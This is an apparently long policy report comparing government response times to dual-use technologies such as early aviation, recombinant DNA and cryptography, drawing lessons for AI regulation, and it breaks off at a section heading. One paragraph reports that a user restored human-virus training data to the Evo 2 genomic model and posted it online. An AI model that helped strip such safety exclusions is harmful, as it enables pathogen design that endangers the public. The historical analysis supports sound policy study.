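# How fast governments have responded to fast-moving dual-use technologies, and what that suggests for AI regulation

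## The pacing problem and how response times are measured

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial or civilian purposes and harmful or military ones. The idea became prominent with nuclear energy (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2026), and people now apply it to genetic engineering, encryption, drones and artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have responded to these technologies with guidelines, conditions on research funding, export controls, licences and criminal penalties, anywhere from months to decades after the first warnings. This record matters now because AI is developing very quickly, lawmakers in several jurisdictions have begun to regulate it, and nobody yet knows whether their rules can keep up.

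"Dual use" has several definitions. European Union export law, as EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* summarises it, covers items with both civil and military uses, including software. The ethics chapter *Concept of Dual Use* adds definitions based on benefit and harm. A strict version counts only harm from weapons of mass destruction, while the version its author prefers also counts large-scale harm that involves no weapon. Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* describes a shift from an older, mainly strategic sense to a newer, mainly moral one.

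Social media counts as dual-use only in the newer sense of the term. A coordinated propaganda campaign fits that sense because it does large-scale harm without a weapon. The effects of ordinary use on teenagers fit less easily because nobody intends them. Including them requires a still broader usage, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* attributes to security analysts at the University of Maryland, who wanted oversight of biological research to cover accidental harm as well as deliberate misuse. Readers who require a military application can fairly discount the social media case.

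### Why law might fall behind

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has written for years about what he and his colleagues call the pacing problem. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he described it as a fast-developing technology affecting society "too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) had argued more fully that computing power and DNA sequencing improve exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts have grown slower to react. The claim about institutions can be checked against counts of rules and statutes.

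Congress, for example, tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Anyone who expected the science to change would have foreseen the contradiction.

Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, rejects the idea that law could wait until a technology nears the market, for two reasons. Lawmakers who follow a technology from early on have less to learn when it arrives, and once other systems depend on a technology, it is difficult to change even if everybody can see a better path. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, published in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that late control works only where the damage builds gradually and can still be undone. Car pollution met that condition, and societies began cleaning it up after millions of dirty cars were already on the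 road, but a released pathogen would not, because nobody can recall it.

Acting early is also difficult, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he argues that while a society can still steer a technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is the Collingridge dilemma, and writers often treat it as the same thing as the pacing problem. Faster institutions would ease the pacing problem but would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because even a parliament that could legislate overnight would not know what to prohibit.

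The severity of the dilemma seems to depend on the risk. Collingridge drew mostly on nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares his argument with the four decades of experience that followed. New technologies often carry hazards that regulators already understand, such as familiar pollutants. Nuclear plants and airlines are harder to analyse, but a limited number of competent organisations run them and could build precaution into equipment, training and routine. The article's difficult cases were those where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended on how people behaved, as with social media, or where the "technology" was a loose bundle of capabilities under one name, as with synthetic biology and AI.

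Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his remedies. A prominent one was corrigibility, a preference for technologies and decisions whose errors people can correct cheaply once they are found. For instance, he advised keeping several options open and relying on many small units rather than a few enormous ones. On this view, a government that acts late but can revise its rule may do better than one that acts early and can't revise it.

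### Lag, delay and the dates that matter

"Slow" regulation can mean two opposite things. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming feasible and a rule restraining it. Regulatory delay is the time between a technology being ready to use and officials approving it, as when a vaccine has finished its trials but is not yet licensed. Most software needs no official approval, so the usual complaint about it is lag, and the same has mostly been true of AI. A government can reduce lag by requiring approval in advance, but this adds delay.

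Driverless cars blur the distinction. Several vehicles completed a long desert course in 2005, in a contest run by the US military's research agency, and Nevada passed the first state law on such cars in 2011. In most states, the law neither permitted nor prohibited them, and Google had driven its own cars more than 100,000 miles before it announced the project in 2010, so the six years before Nevada's law were hardly a wait for permission. The law was not much of a restraint either, since Google had lobbied for it.

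Claims about pace are hard to test without dates. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it "safe to say" that comprehensive traditional regulation of AI would not arrive "for some time", barring a disaster. The European Union's AI Act entered into force five and a half years later, in August 2024, without a disaster prompting it. This could count for or against his prediction, depending on how long "some time" is.

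Comparing response times therefore requires fixed dates. The *warning date* is when experts first publicly documented a specific danger. The *first official act* is the first step a public body took on that danger, whether or not it was binding, so a committee of inquiry counts. The *binding rule* is the first rule in force that carries a penalty, and loss of public funding counts as a penalty. *Reaction time* runs from the warning date to the first official act, and *rule time* runs from the warning date to the binding rule. Rule time is never shorter than reaction time, because a binding rule is itself an official act. The difference between them is the period in which a government relied on study, advice or voluntary measures.

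The *enforcement date* is when a public body first used, or became able to use, its powers under the binding rule, and it can fall well after the rule itself. *Revision time* is the time from the binding rule to its first substantive change. A *triggering incident* is a sudden, visible event that puts a risk on the political agenda. It can come at any point and may explain why a stalled response suddenly moved.

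The word "binding" separates hard law, which a government can enforce directly, from soft law. Soft law, in Marchant's usage, sets expectations that a government cannot enforce directly, through professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and the like. He considers it the best available answer to the pacing problem, mainly because people can adopt and revise it quickly. Private bodies can sometimes enforce it, as when leading journals refuse stem cell papers from researchers who have not followed the field's agreed standards. But participants can also abandon it. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* (2025) notes that X, formerly Twitter, left the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. Some instruments are hard to classify. Guidelines that a funding agency backs by withholding grants are nominally soft law, but under the definition above they are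 binding on everyone who takes the money.

### What aviation does to the clock

The United States is often said to have taken 23 years to regulate flying, from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. For much of that time, though, there was hardly an industry to regulate. *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line* (Provenzo, 1979) describes what historians commonly recognise as the first regularly scheduled airline, which flew across Tampa Bay in Florida for three months from January 1, 1914. Counting from that date shortens the response time by ten years.

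The measured response time also depends on which government action counts as the response. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s own history, the first detailed regulations followed the Act by seven months, with a $500 fine for failing to apply for a licence, and the first federal pilot licence came the next April. Before the federal government acted, Connecticut's governor had signed a law on June 8, 1911 on registering aircraft and licensing their operators, which *Airborne Pioneers*, a Connecticut history essay, calls the world's first aviation law.

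| Clock stops at | From first powered flight (December 1903) | From first scheduled airline (January 1914) |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's licensing law, June 1911 | 7 years 6 months | the law came first |
| Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 years 5 months | 12 years 5 months |
| First federal regulations, December 1926 | 23 years | 13 years |
| First federal pilot licence, April 1927 | 23 years 4 months | 13 years 3 months |

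The first flight marks when flying became feasible and the first airline marks when it was a business, but the danger became obvious between the two, around 1910, when exhibition flying grew popular and accidents were frequent. Counting from 1910, Connecticut took about a year to act and Congress about sixteen.

Britain was quicker. Parliament legislated on aviation in 1911, though some tallies date British aviation rules from 1920. Officials had drafted a comprehensive bill in 1910 but could not find parliamentary time for it. Then, in the spring of 1911, aeroplanes flew over the crowds at the University Boat Race and at a flying meeting in Hendon, and an accident in Paris killed the French war minister. A much shorter Act became law on June 2, six days before Connecticut's. It let a minister close areas to aircraft, with prison or a fine for offenders. Winston Churchill told the Commons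 that the only aim was "to safeguard fortified places" and to keep aircraft from flying over very large crowds (Hansard, 1911).

The Act covered only danger to the public, and the Admiralty and the War Office were soon uneasy that the government could not restrict flights for national defence. In February 1913, amid a scare over mysterious airships, Parliament took six days to pass a second Act, which allowed aircraft over prohibited areas to be shot down. According to the historical essay *Air-port ’13*, the accompanying rules suited aviation's pioneers but not the routine flying of the interwar years. Britain's reaction time was excellent and its revision time was twenty months, but it still had to legislate again once ordinary passengers began to fly.

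In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Five weeks later, on June 10, the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules requiring exchanges to pause trading in a share after its price moved 10% in five minutes. That was very fast for a federal agency, but the rules covered only stocks in certain indexes and some derivatives, so trading in a share could stop while trading in a product based on it continued.

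The slow response did not turn out badly. The 1926 Act came at the urging of airline and aircraft businesses, which thought flying could not reach its commercial potential without federal action, and commercial aviation went on to become extremely safe. An earlier law might have saved some of the people who died in the meantime, but the length of the delay is a poor guide to the quality of the rule that followed. Even a good outcome is ambiguous evidence that a response was sound. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this point about early genetic engineering. Scientists assessed the risk, research went ahead and no catastrophe followed, but that could be because the assessment was sound or because everybody was lucky.

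### Which cases get remembered

Recombinant DNA, cryptography, drones, social media and synthetic biology are useful to compare because they give governments very different points of control. Scientists who depended heavily on public money did the early work on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, can be shared as mathematics and needs no factory. Drones are cheap and anyone can buy them. A few companies run the largest social media platforms across many jurisdictions, and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things from designed DNA, relies on firms that make DNA to order. AI shares features with most of these technologies. A few companies build the strongest models, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. RAND, the American research institute, included encryption and genetic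 engineering in its comparison of historical analogues for AI.

These five are not a random sample, however, because technologies become famous in policy circles by provoking an argument. Some other risks are largely forgotten by the public. Around the turn of the century, a few physicists took seriously the possibility that new particle colliders could start a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts assessed the danger, the experiments went ahead, and the episode rarely features in debates about regulation. Other risks get attention only after a long delay. Climate change reached the policy agenda two to three decades after scientists had shown that it could matter.

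Average response times also leave out technologies that governments never regulate. Suppose experts raise alarms about ten technologies, and governments regulate six of them after an average of eight years and never regulate the other four. The reported average would be eight years, based only on the six that were regulated. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, is a real example of an unregulated case. Marchant took part in discussions in the mid-2000s in which some people insisted that only binding law would do, but in 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to the field. That could be neglect, or existing chemical and product law may have been enough, but either way the rule time has no end date. Five well-documented controversies can show how a response came about and what sped it up or slowed it down, but they can't show how likely a government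 is to respond at all.

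## Archival history: recombinant DNA from 1973

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into the DNA of another. They used restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join. A researcher could attach a toad gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium would then copy the toad gene whenever it divided.

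That bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether *E. coli* would copy the result. Critics feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes might colonise a laboratory worker and spread, and that somebody would give a harmless microbe a toxin or resistance to antibiotics. Many of the people entering the field had little training in handling germs. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes researchers sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth, protected only by a cotton plug. Donald Fredrickson wrote as an insider, having directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

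### Which warning starts the clock

The earliest warning came on June 28, 1971, when Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, phoned Berg to object to the SV40 experiment. Berg consulted colleagues and that autumn postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. He also organised a meeting on tumour viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Neither the call nor the meeting can serve as the warning date, because the call was private and the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

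The public warning came out of the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small specialist gathering in New Hampshire in June 1973. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told the participants that he and a colleague had used the enzyme EcoRI to join two plasmids. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, to set up a committee on the problem, and to publish their request. Singer and Söll's letter, dated July 17, warned of new plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". *Science* printed it on September 21.

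The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, which met for a single day in April 1974. Its report, usually called the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* on July 26. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. It also called for an international meeting and asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee. NIH set up the advisory committee on October 7 and issued binding Guidelines on June 23, 1976.

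| Clock starts at | To the NIH advisory committee (October 7, 1974) | To the NIH Guidelines (June 23, 1976) |
|---|---|---|
| Pollack's phone call, June 28, 1971 | 39 months | 60 months |
| Singer–Söll letter written, July 17, 1973 | 15 months | 35 months |
| Singer–Söll letter in print, September 21, 1973 | 12½ months | 33 months |
| Berg letter in print, July 26, 1974 | 73 days | 23 months |

Strictly, the warning date is September 21, 1973, when experts first described the danger in public. That makes the reaction time about a year, but the scientists' own deliberations took up most of it. The Academy's president passed the letter to a new division that had not yet held its first meeting, Berg took charge over the winter, and his group met in the spring. The Berg letter asked a government agency to take a specific step, and the agency did so in 73 days.

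Other governments were at least as quick. Britain's research councils set up a working party under Lord Ashby within about a month of the Berg letter. Fredrickson notes that France's state research-funding agency applied the moratorium in its grant reviews that same summer. Since loss of public funding counts as a penalty, the French agency arguably had a binding rule within weeks.

### From Asilomar to the Guidelines

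The international meeting took place at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975. Berg chose about 150 participants, roughly 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists also attended, on condition that they file nothing until the meeting ended.

The participants argued for three days. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked the plasmid panel for a show of hands on who had experience with germs that cause epidemics, and its members admitted that they had too little. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted without the panel's restrictions. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted a different safeguard, *biological containment*, which means using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen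 in court if somebody fell ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the scientists' experiments. According to Fredrickson, the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

Berg's organising committee wrote a statement overnight, and the participants approved it shortly before lunch the next day, with four or five hands raised against. It said that most work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk, but that some experiments were too dangerous for any existing facility. It also said that the standards should be strictest "at the beginning" and change as people learned more (excerpted in Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

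NIH's advisory committee first met as the conference ended and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. If those rules count as binding, the time from the Berg letter to binding rules falls from 23 months to seven. But the committee could only advise, so June 1976 is the safer date for the first binding rules.

The permanent rules took another sixteen months. A subcommittee wrote a draft, the full committee revised it in July 1975, and most people who wrote in complained that it was too lax. A second subcommittee produced a stricter version. In December the committee compared the three texts and voted on them item by item. After a public meeting in February 1976, Fredrickson issued the Guidelines in June. Some histories date them to July, when they appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

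The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a scheme that assigned each type of experiment a physical and a biological level of containment. The physical levels ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. The lowest biological level, EK1, meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 meant a strain weakened so that, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirming the weakness by feeding the bacteria to animals.

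### How a grant condition binds, and whom it misses

Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA, but NIH could impose the Guidelines because a funder can attach conditions to its money. Universities signed agreements with NIH, local biosafety committees checked their laboratories, and researchers who broke the rules could lose grants. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that NIH and another federal agency, the National Science Foundation, paid for most of the research. So in 1976 the threat of losing grants applied to nearly everybody in the field. It also applied to work done abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without authorisation. NIH ended several of his grants early and made him attach the report of its investigation to new applications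 for three years.

The Guidelines were weakest in private industry, because a firm that took no federal money had nothing to lose by ignoring them. Boyer's company, Genentech, was founded the year they were issued. As far as anyone knows, the firms complied. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute case study on possible precedents for preparing for AI risks, Grace (2015) attributes this mostly to social pressure, and adds that companies had more money for safety than universities did. Around 1980 Genentech and the drug maker Eli Lilly voluntarily sent their plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee, whose members then had to decide whether to close their meetings to protect trade secrets. The evidence for full compliance is weak, because it rests largely on the recollections of scientists who helped design the system, and NIH had no authority to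 inspect the firms.

Britain took longer to impose binding rules. Ashby's working party reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. It wanted the research to continue under a code of practice and thought a statutory system would be "unreasonably difficult to introduce", according to the government's reply (Hansard, 1975). Ministers were less sure, and in August 1975 they appointed a second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, to draft the code and consider stricter controls. They asked scientists to hold off on the most hazardous work in the meantime. Williams's group finished its report a year later. In December 1976, 28 months after the Berg letter, the government named the members of a Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to examine laboratories' proposals and advise on precautions (Hansard, 1976).

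In *Risk and regulatory culture*, Huzair (2020) argues that Britain did not simply copy the United States. British discussions began in 1970, and government, industry and trade unions treated recombinant DNA largely as a question of safety at work. Britain therefore regulated it under health and safety law, which covers employers regardless of who funds the research. The regulations came into force in August 1978. Britain took four years to make a legal rule, about twice as long as the United States took to attach a condition to its grants, but the British rule applied to companies.

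The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, moved faster than either government. On June 8, 1976, a local weekly ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard" about a laboratory the university planned to build. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, called a public hearing for June 23, the day NIH issued the Guidelines. On July 7 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments in the P3 and P4 categories, 29 days after the story appeared.

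The council later extended the moratorium for three months and referred the question to a review board of nine residents, none of them a working researcher. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. In January 1977 it unanimously concluded that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, and the council enacted nearly all of its recommendations as a city ordinance the next month. Unlike a grant condition, the ordinance applied whether or not a laboratory took federal money.

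Activists thought the moratorium covered the wrong experiments. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), members of a group of radical scientists pointed out that the moratorium did not cover the work NIH rated less dangerous, which required almost no physical barriers. NIH's ratings depended on judgments about "higher" and "lower" organisms, and nobody had measured the risks. If the ratings were wrong, the people of Cambridge were more exposed to the permitted experiments than to the forbidden ones. Nobody could refute this in 1976, although later evidence supported NIH.

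Meanwhile, people in Washington assumed a federal law was coming. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a presidential commission on human cloning, describes a March 1977 meeting at the National Academy of Sciences where protesters sang and unfurled a banner quoting Hitler, which an exasperated biologist tore down. Members of Congress eventually introduced sixteen bills, but none passed. The historian Susan Wright, on whom Huzair draws, thinks scientists backed by industry first blocked legislation and then pressed for looser rules. Berg told Grace in an interview that a ban lost support because of the prospect of commercial products.

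### Did the rules work?

Everyone seems to have obeyed the voluntary pause of 1974–75. Cook-Deegan found no known violations, and Grace calls compliance universal. Complying was fairly easy, though, because the pause lasted seven months, the field was small, and Berg's group had kept the list of deferred experiments short, partly so that colleagues would accept it.

In January 1977 the NIH committee approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but under the Guidelines nobody could use it until the director of NIH had certified it. Two young researchers at UCSF used it before it was certified to copy the rat genes for insulin and growth hormone. The insulin gene was the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. The researcher responsible had been in the country for six months and apparently did not understand that approval and certification were different. News of such decisions travelled by telephone, and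 the NIH office in charge described itself as "desperately understaffed".

According to Cook-Deegan's chronology, a laboratory meeting on February 4, 1977 made clear that the plasmid was uncertified, but the researcher did not destroy the insulin clones until March 19, after his laboratory chief had spoken to NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically less safe. The laboratory's directors announced their success at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt, which the public learned about on September 30 from a reporter at *Science*. In October, *DNA Violations* (1977), in The Harvard Crimson, still repeated the scientists' assurance that they had destroyed the material as soon as they noticed the mistake. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action, but in December 1995 a federal judge in a patent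 case over the insulin gene questioned how complete those investigations had been.

No one was in danger, and NIH certified pBR322 that July. But the episode is poor evidence that the system could police itself. A senior NIH official knew of the breach about six months before the public did, and it became a scandal only because a journalist wrote about it.

The agency was tougher on Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly called the dangers imaginary. After an environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments, NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months during an investigation that cleared him. NIH was evidently willing to carry out its threat to withhold money, though it first did so over a paperwork problem.

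Loosening the rules took longer than writing them. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that there was little danger of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into a serious pathogen, yet NIH did not substantially relax the Guidelines until the end of 1978. The revision time was therefore about 30 months, compared with a rule time of 23 months from the Berg letter. Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, thinks the biggest mistake of 1976 was the lack of a clear procedure for revision, which made any proposal to change the rules look like an attempt to break them. The National Library of Medicine's history mentions a provision for amendments, though such a provision does not in itself set a timetable. By early 1979 even Singer was complaining that the committee had come to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

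NIH relaxed the rules quickly after that, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Walters estimates that the whole exercise delayed research by two or three years at most. By the standard of Collingridge, who wanted decisions that were easy to correct, this is a fairly good result. The Asilomar statement told people to expect changes, and NIH could make them without an act of Congress, though the first big one still took two and a half years.

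Nobody has documented an outbreak caused by recombinant DNA research, but that alone is little evidence that the rules worked. Fredrickson argued that a fair assessment of Asilomar must leave out both the harms that never appeared and the benefits that did, because nobody in 1975 could know about either. Grace concludes that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, in which case almost any rules would have seemed to succeed. The crippled bacteria used as a safeguard also turned out to be less disabled than claimed.

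It is harder to say what would have happened if the danger had been real. Grace imagines organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, with good procedures halving the chance. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a mild stomach ache, but if the organism would destroy civilisation, they would only delay the destruction by about a month. Scientists could have moved an experiment into a stricter category if it had looked more dangerous, but Grace doubts that they would have shut down a large part of their own field on suspicion alone. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. The clearest benefit was that biochemists who had been careless with microbes learned to handle them properly, though this was a side effect.

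The rules also ignored deliberate misuse. Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the 1975 conference by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. Governments had recently agreed a treaty against biological weapons, and many people considered the matter largely settled, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Later revelations that some states had defied the treaty made this look naive. One working group still included a warning about military uses in its report. Containment levels protect against accidents but do little to stop someone who wants to release an organism, a gap that later rules on ordering synthetic DNA try to fill. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked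 in the field at the time, says that people feared recombinant DNA both too much and too little.

### A model of self-government, or a warning

Asilomar's admirers say that scientists noticed a danger in their own work, stopped, told the public and accepted strict rules before anybody was hurt. Walters contrasts this with officials' early reassurances about AIDS in the blood supply and about mad cow disease. The National Library of Medicine also credits the episode with calming public fears and letting the research proceed safely.

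The historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut draws a different lesson from Asilomar. In *Taking responsibility*, written for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that its real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which can secure their autonomy for a while, but "ultimately it has engendered reactive distrust". The record supports part of this argument. Berg picked the participants, nearly all of whom wanted the research to continue. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public involvement, but the conference never formally discussed it. Within two years the scientists were defending themselves before city councils and Congress.

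The Cambridge review board does not fit Hurlbut's argument well, however. Residents with no stake in the research studied the question for months and endorsed rules very close to the scientists' own, and the council adopted them unanimously. Distrust in Cambridge seems to have eased once outsiders had a real say. This supports involving the public early, as Hurlbut's critique would also suggest, but it does not show that the scientists' technical judgment was self-serving.

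Wright goes further and calls it a myth that scientists struck a bargain, accepting restrictions in exchange for governing themselves. In a passage that Peterson reproduces, she objects that NIH dismantled the controls about five years later "without anything like adequate knowledge of the hazards". Decades of uneventful research since then weaken this objection, though they do not prove that officials in 1980 knew enough to be confident. Berg doubted that his model would work again. He wrote in 2001 that the scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form, whereas newer disputes involve commercial interests and moral conflicts that no conference could resolve.

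The anniversary meeting of February 2025 gave some support to Berg's doubts. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), it brought together 300 people from 25 countries and many walks of life, a far broader group than Berg had invited. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, the historian who led the organising, opened the meeting by describing three rival memories of 1975, as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of good science, and as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. The meeting ended without a joint statement. Over the next three months participants drafted 27 separate "entreaties", each needing endorsement from only a tenth of those attending. The 1975 conference had produced its single text overnight, and NIH's committee had taken it up almost at once.

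One of the cases they discussed involved AI. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences from across the living world, left viruses that infect people out of its training data so that nobody could use it to design them. Within a month of publication, a user had added the viral data back and posted the altered model online. In 1974, almost everyone able to do the forbidden experiments knew Berg's colleagues or depended on grants, unlike a stranger with a copy of a published model.

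## Archival history: cryptography since 1976

American officials had no rule for recombinant DNA when biologists first spliced genes, but they already controlled encryption, which scrambles messages so that only somebody with the right key can read them. The United States and its Cold War allies treated it as a munition, and firms needed a licence to export it. Yet encryption is not the best governed of the five technologies, so acting early is not enough.

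Until the 1970s the sender and recipient of a coded message needed the same key, so they had to meet or trust a courier. This was practical for armies and embassies but not for strangers. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution, *public-key cryptography*. As Kehl, Wilson and Bankston explain in *Doomed to Repeat History?* (2015), each person has two linked keys. Anybody can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner of the matching private key can unlock it.

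Diffie and Hellman also showed how two people can agree on a secret while others listen. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 11 and 2. Alice secretly picks 3, raises 2 to that power, divides by 11 and announces the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 4, does the same and announces 5. Alice raises Bob's 5 to the power 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. Both now hold a number that neither announced. An eavesdropper would have to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 8, which is easy with numbers this small but infeasible when they run to hundreds of digits.

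*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), Wallerstein's paper for the national academies, lists several reasons why published cryptography research worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they had. The research might also help them attack American codes, and some American equipment dated from just after the Second World War. But Wallerstein adds that too much secrecy could also harm national security, because businesses needed strong encryption to protect their data from foreign agents.

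### An old rule meets a new idea

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute, which had published Hellman's work. He warned that it and its authors could be prosecuted under the arms-export regulations for publishing articles on encryption. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in *Stanford* magazine that journalists at *Science* discovered Meyer worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative. July 1977 is the natural warning date, since an expert had described the danger and the national press reported it. The binding rule was already in force, so the rule time is zero.

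It was much less clear that the rule covered a lecture. Hellman and two graduate students were due to give papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell on October 10. Three days before, Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised them that publishing was legal, though he conceded that others read the law differently. He told Hellman that Stanford would defend them in court but could not go to jail for them. On his advice, Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him on stage, and none of them was prosecuted.

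Officials used their power over patents more forcefully. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied to patent an encryption device that same month. Six months later the Patent Office told him he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978.

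Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. An internal panel gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or ask researchers to cooperate. He first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anybody writes it down. A declassified NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

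The remaining option was cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education convened a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. It proposed instead that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

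By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Its officials still feared that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, and nothing in the arrangement would have stopped one. Accounts differ on how long the review lasted. Corrigan-Gibbs puts it at a decade and reports Inman's view that it fell apart as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no lasting chilling effect on research. Perhaps the review formally continued after most authors had stopped submitting papers.

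The arrangement was workable because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The recombinant DNA Guidelines had relied on a similarly small community, but the agency that worried about that research also funded it, whereas the National Science Foundation, not the NSA, funded most academic cryptographers. When the NSA offered in 1980 to take over funding a proposal by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA public-key system, he feared that his work would be classified. The Foundation funded him instead, on condition that he report anything that might need classifying.

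The NSA did better with technical standards. In 1977 the government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that banks and other businesses soon adopted. Its key was 56 bits long, and every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. Diffie and Hellman campaigned for a longer key. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had weakened the standard. But according to the declassified history, the agency pressed IBM, the designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. The agency's changes also strengthened DES against an attack that few outsiders knew about.

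Inman later decided that he had worried too much. Foreign governments adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he had expected, and for years there was "no demand" from anybody else. Export controls and the NSA's influence over standards may also have slowed adoption, but his recollection is not enough to tell whether they did.

### PGP, Clipper and a spare key for the government

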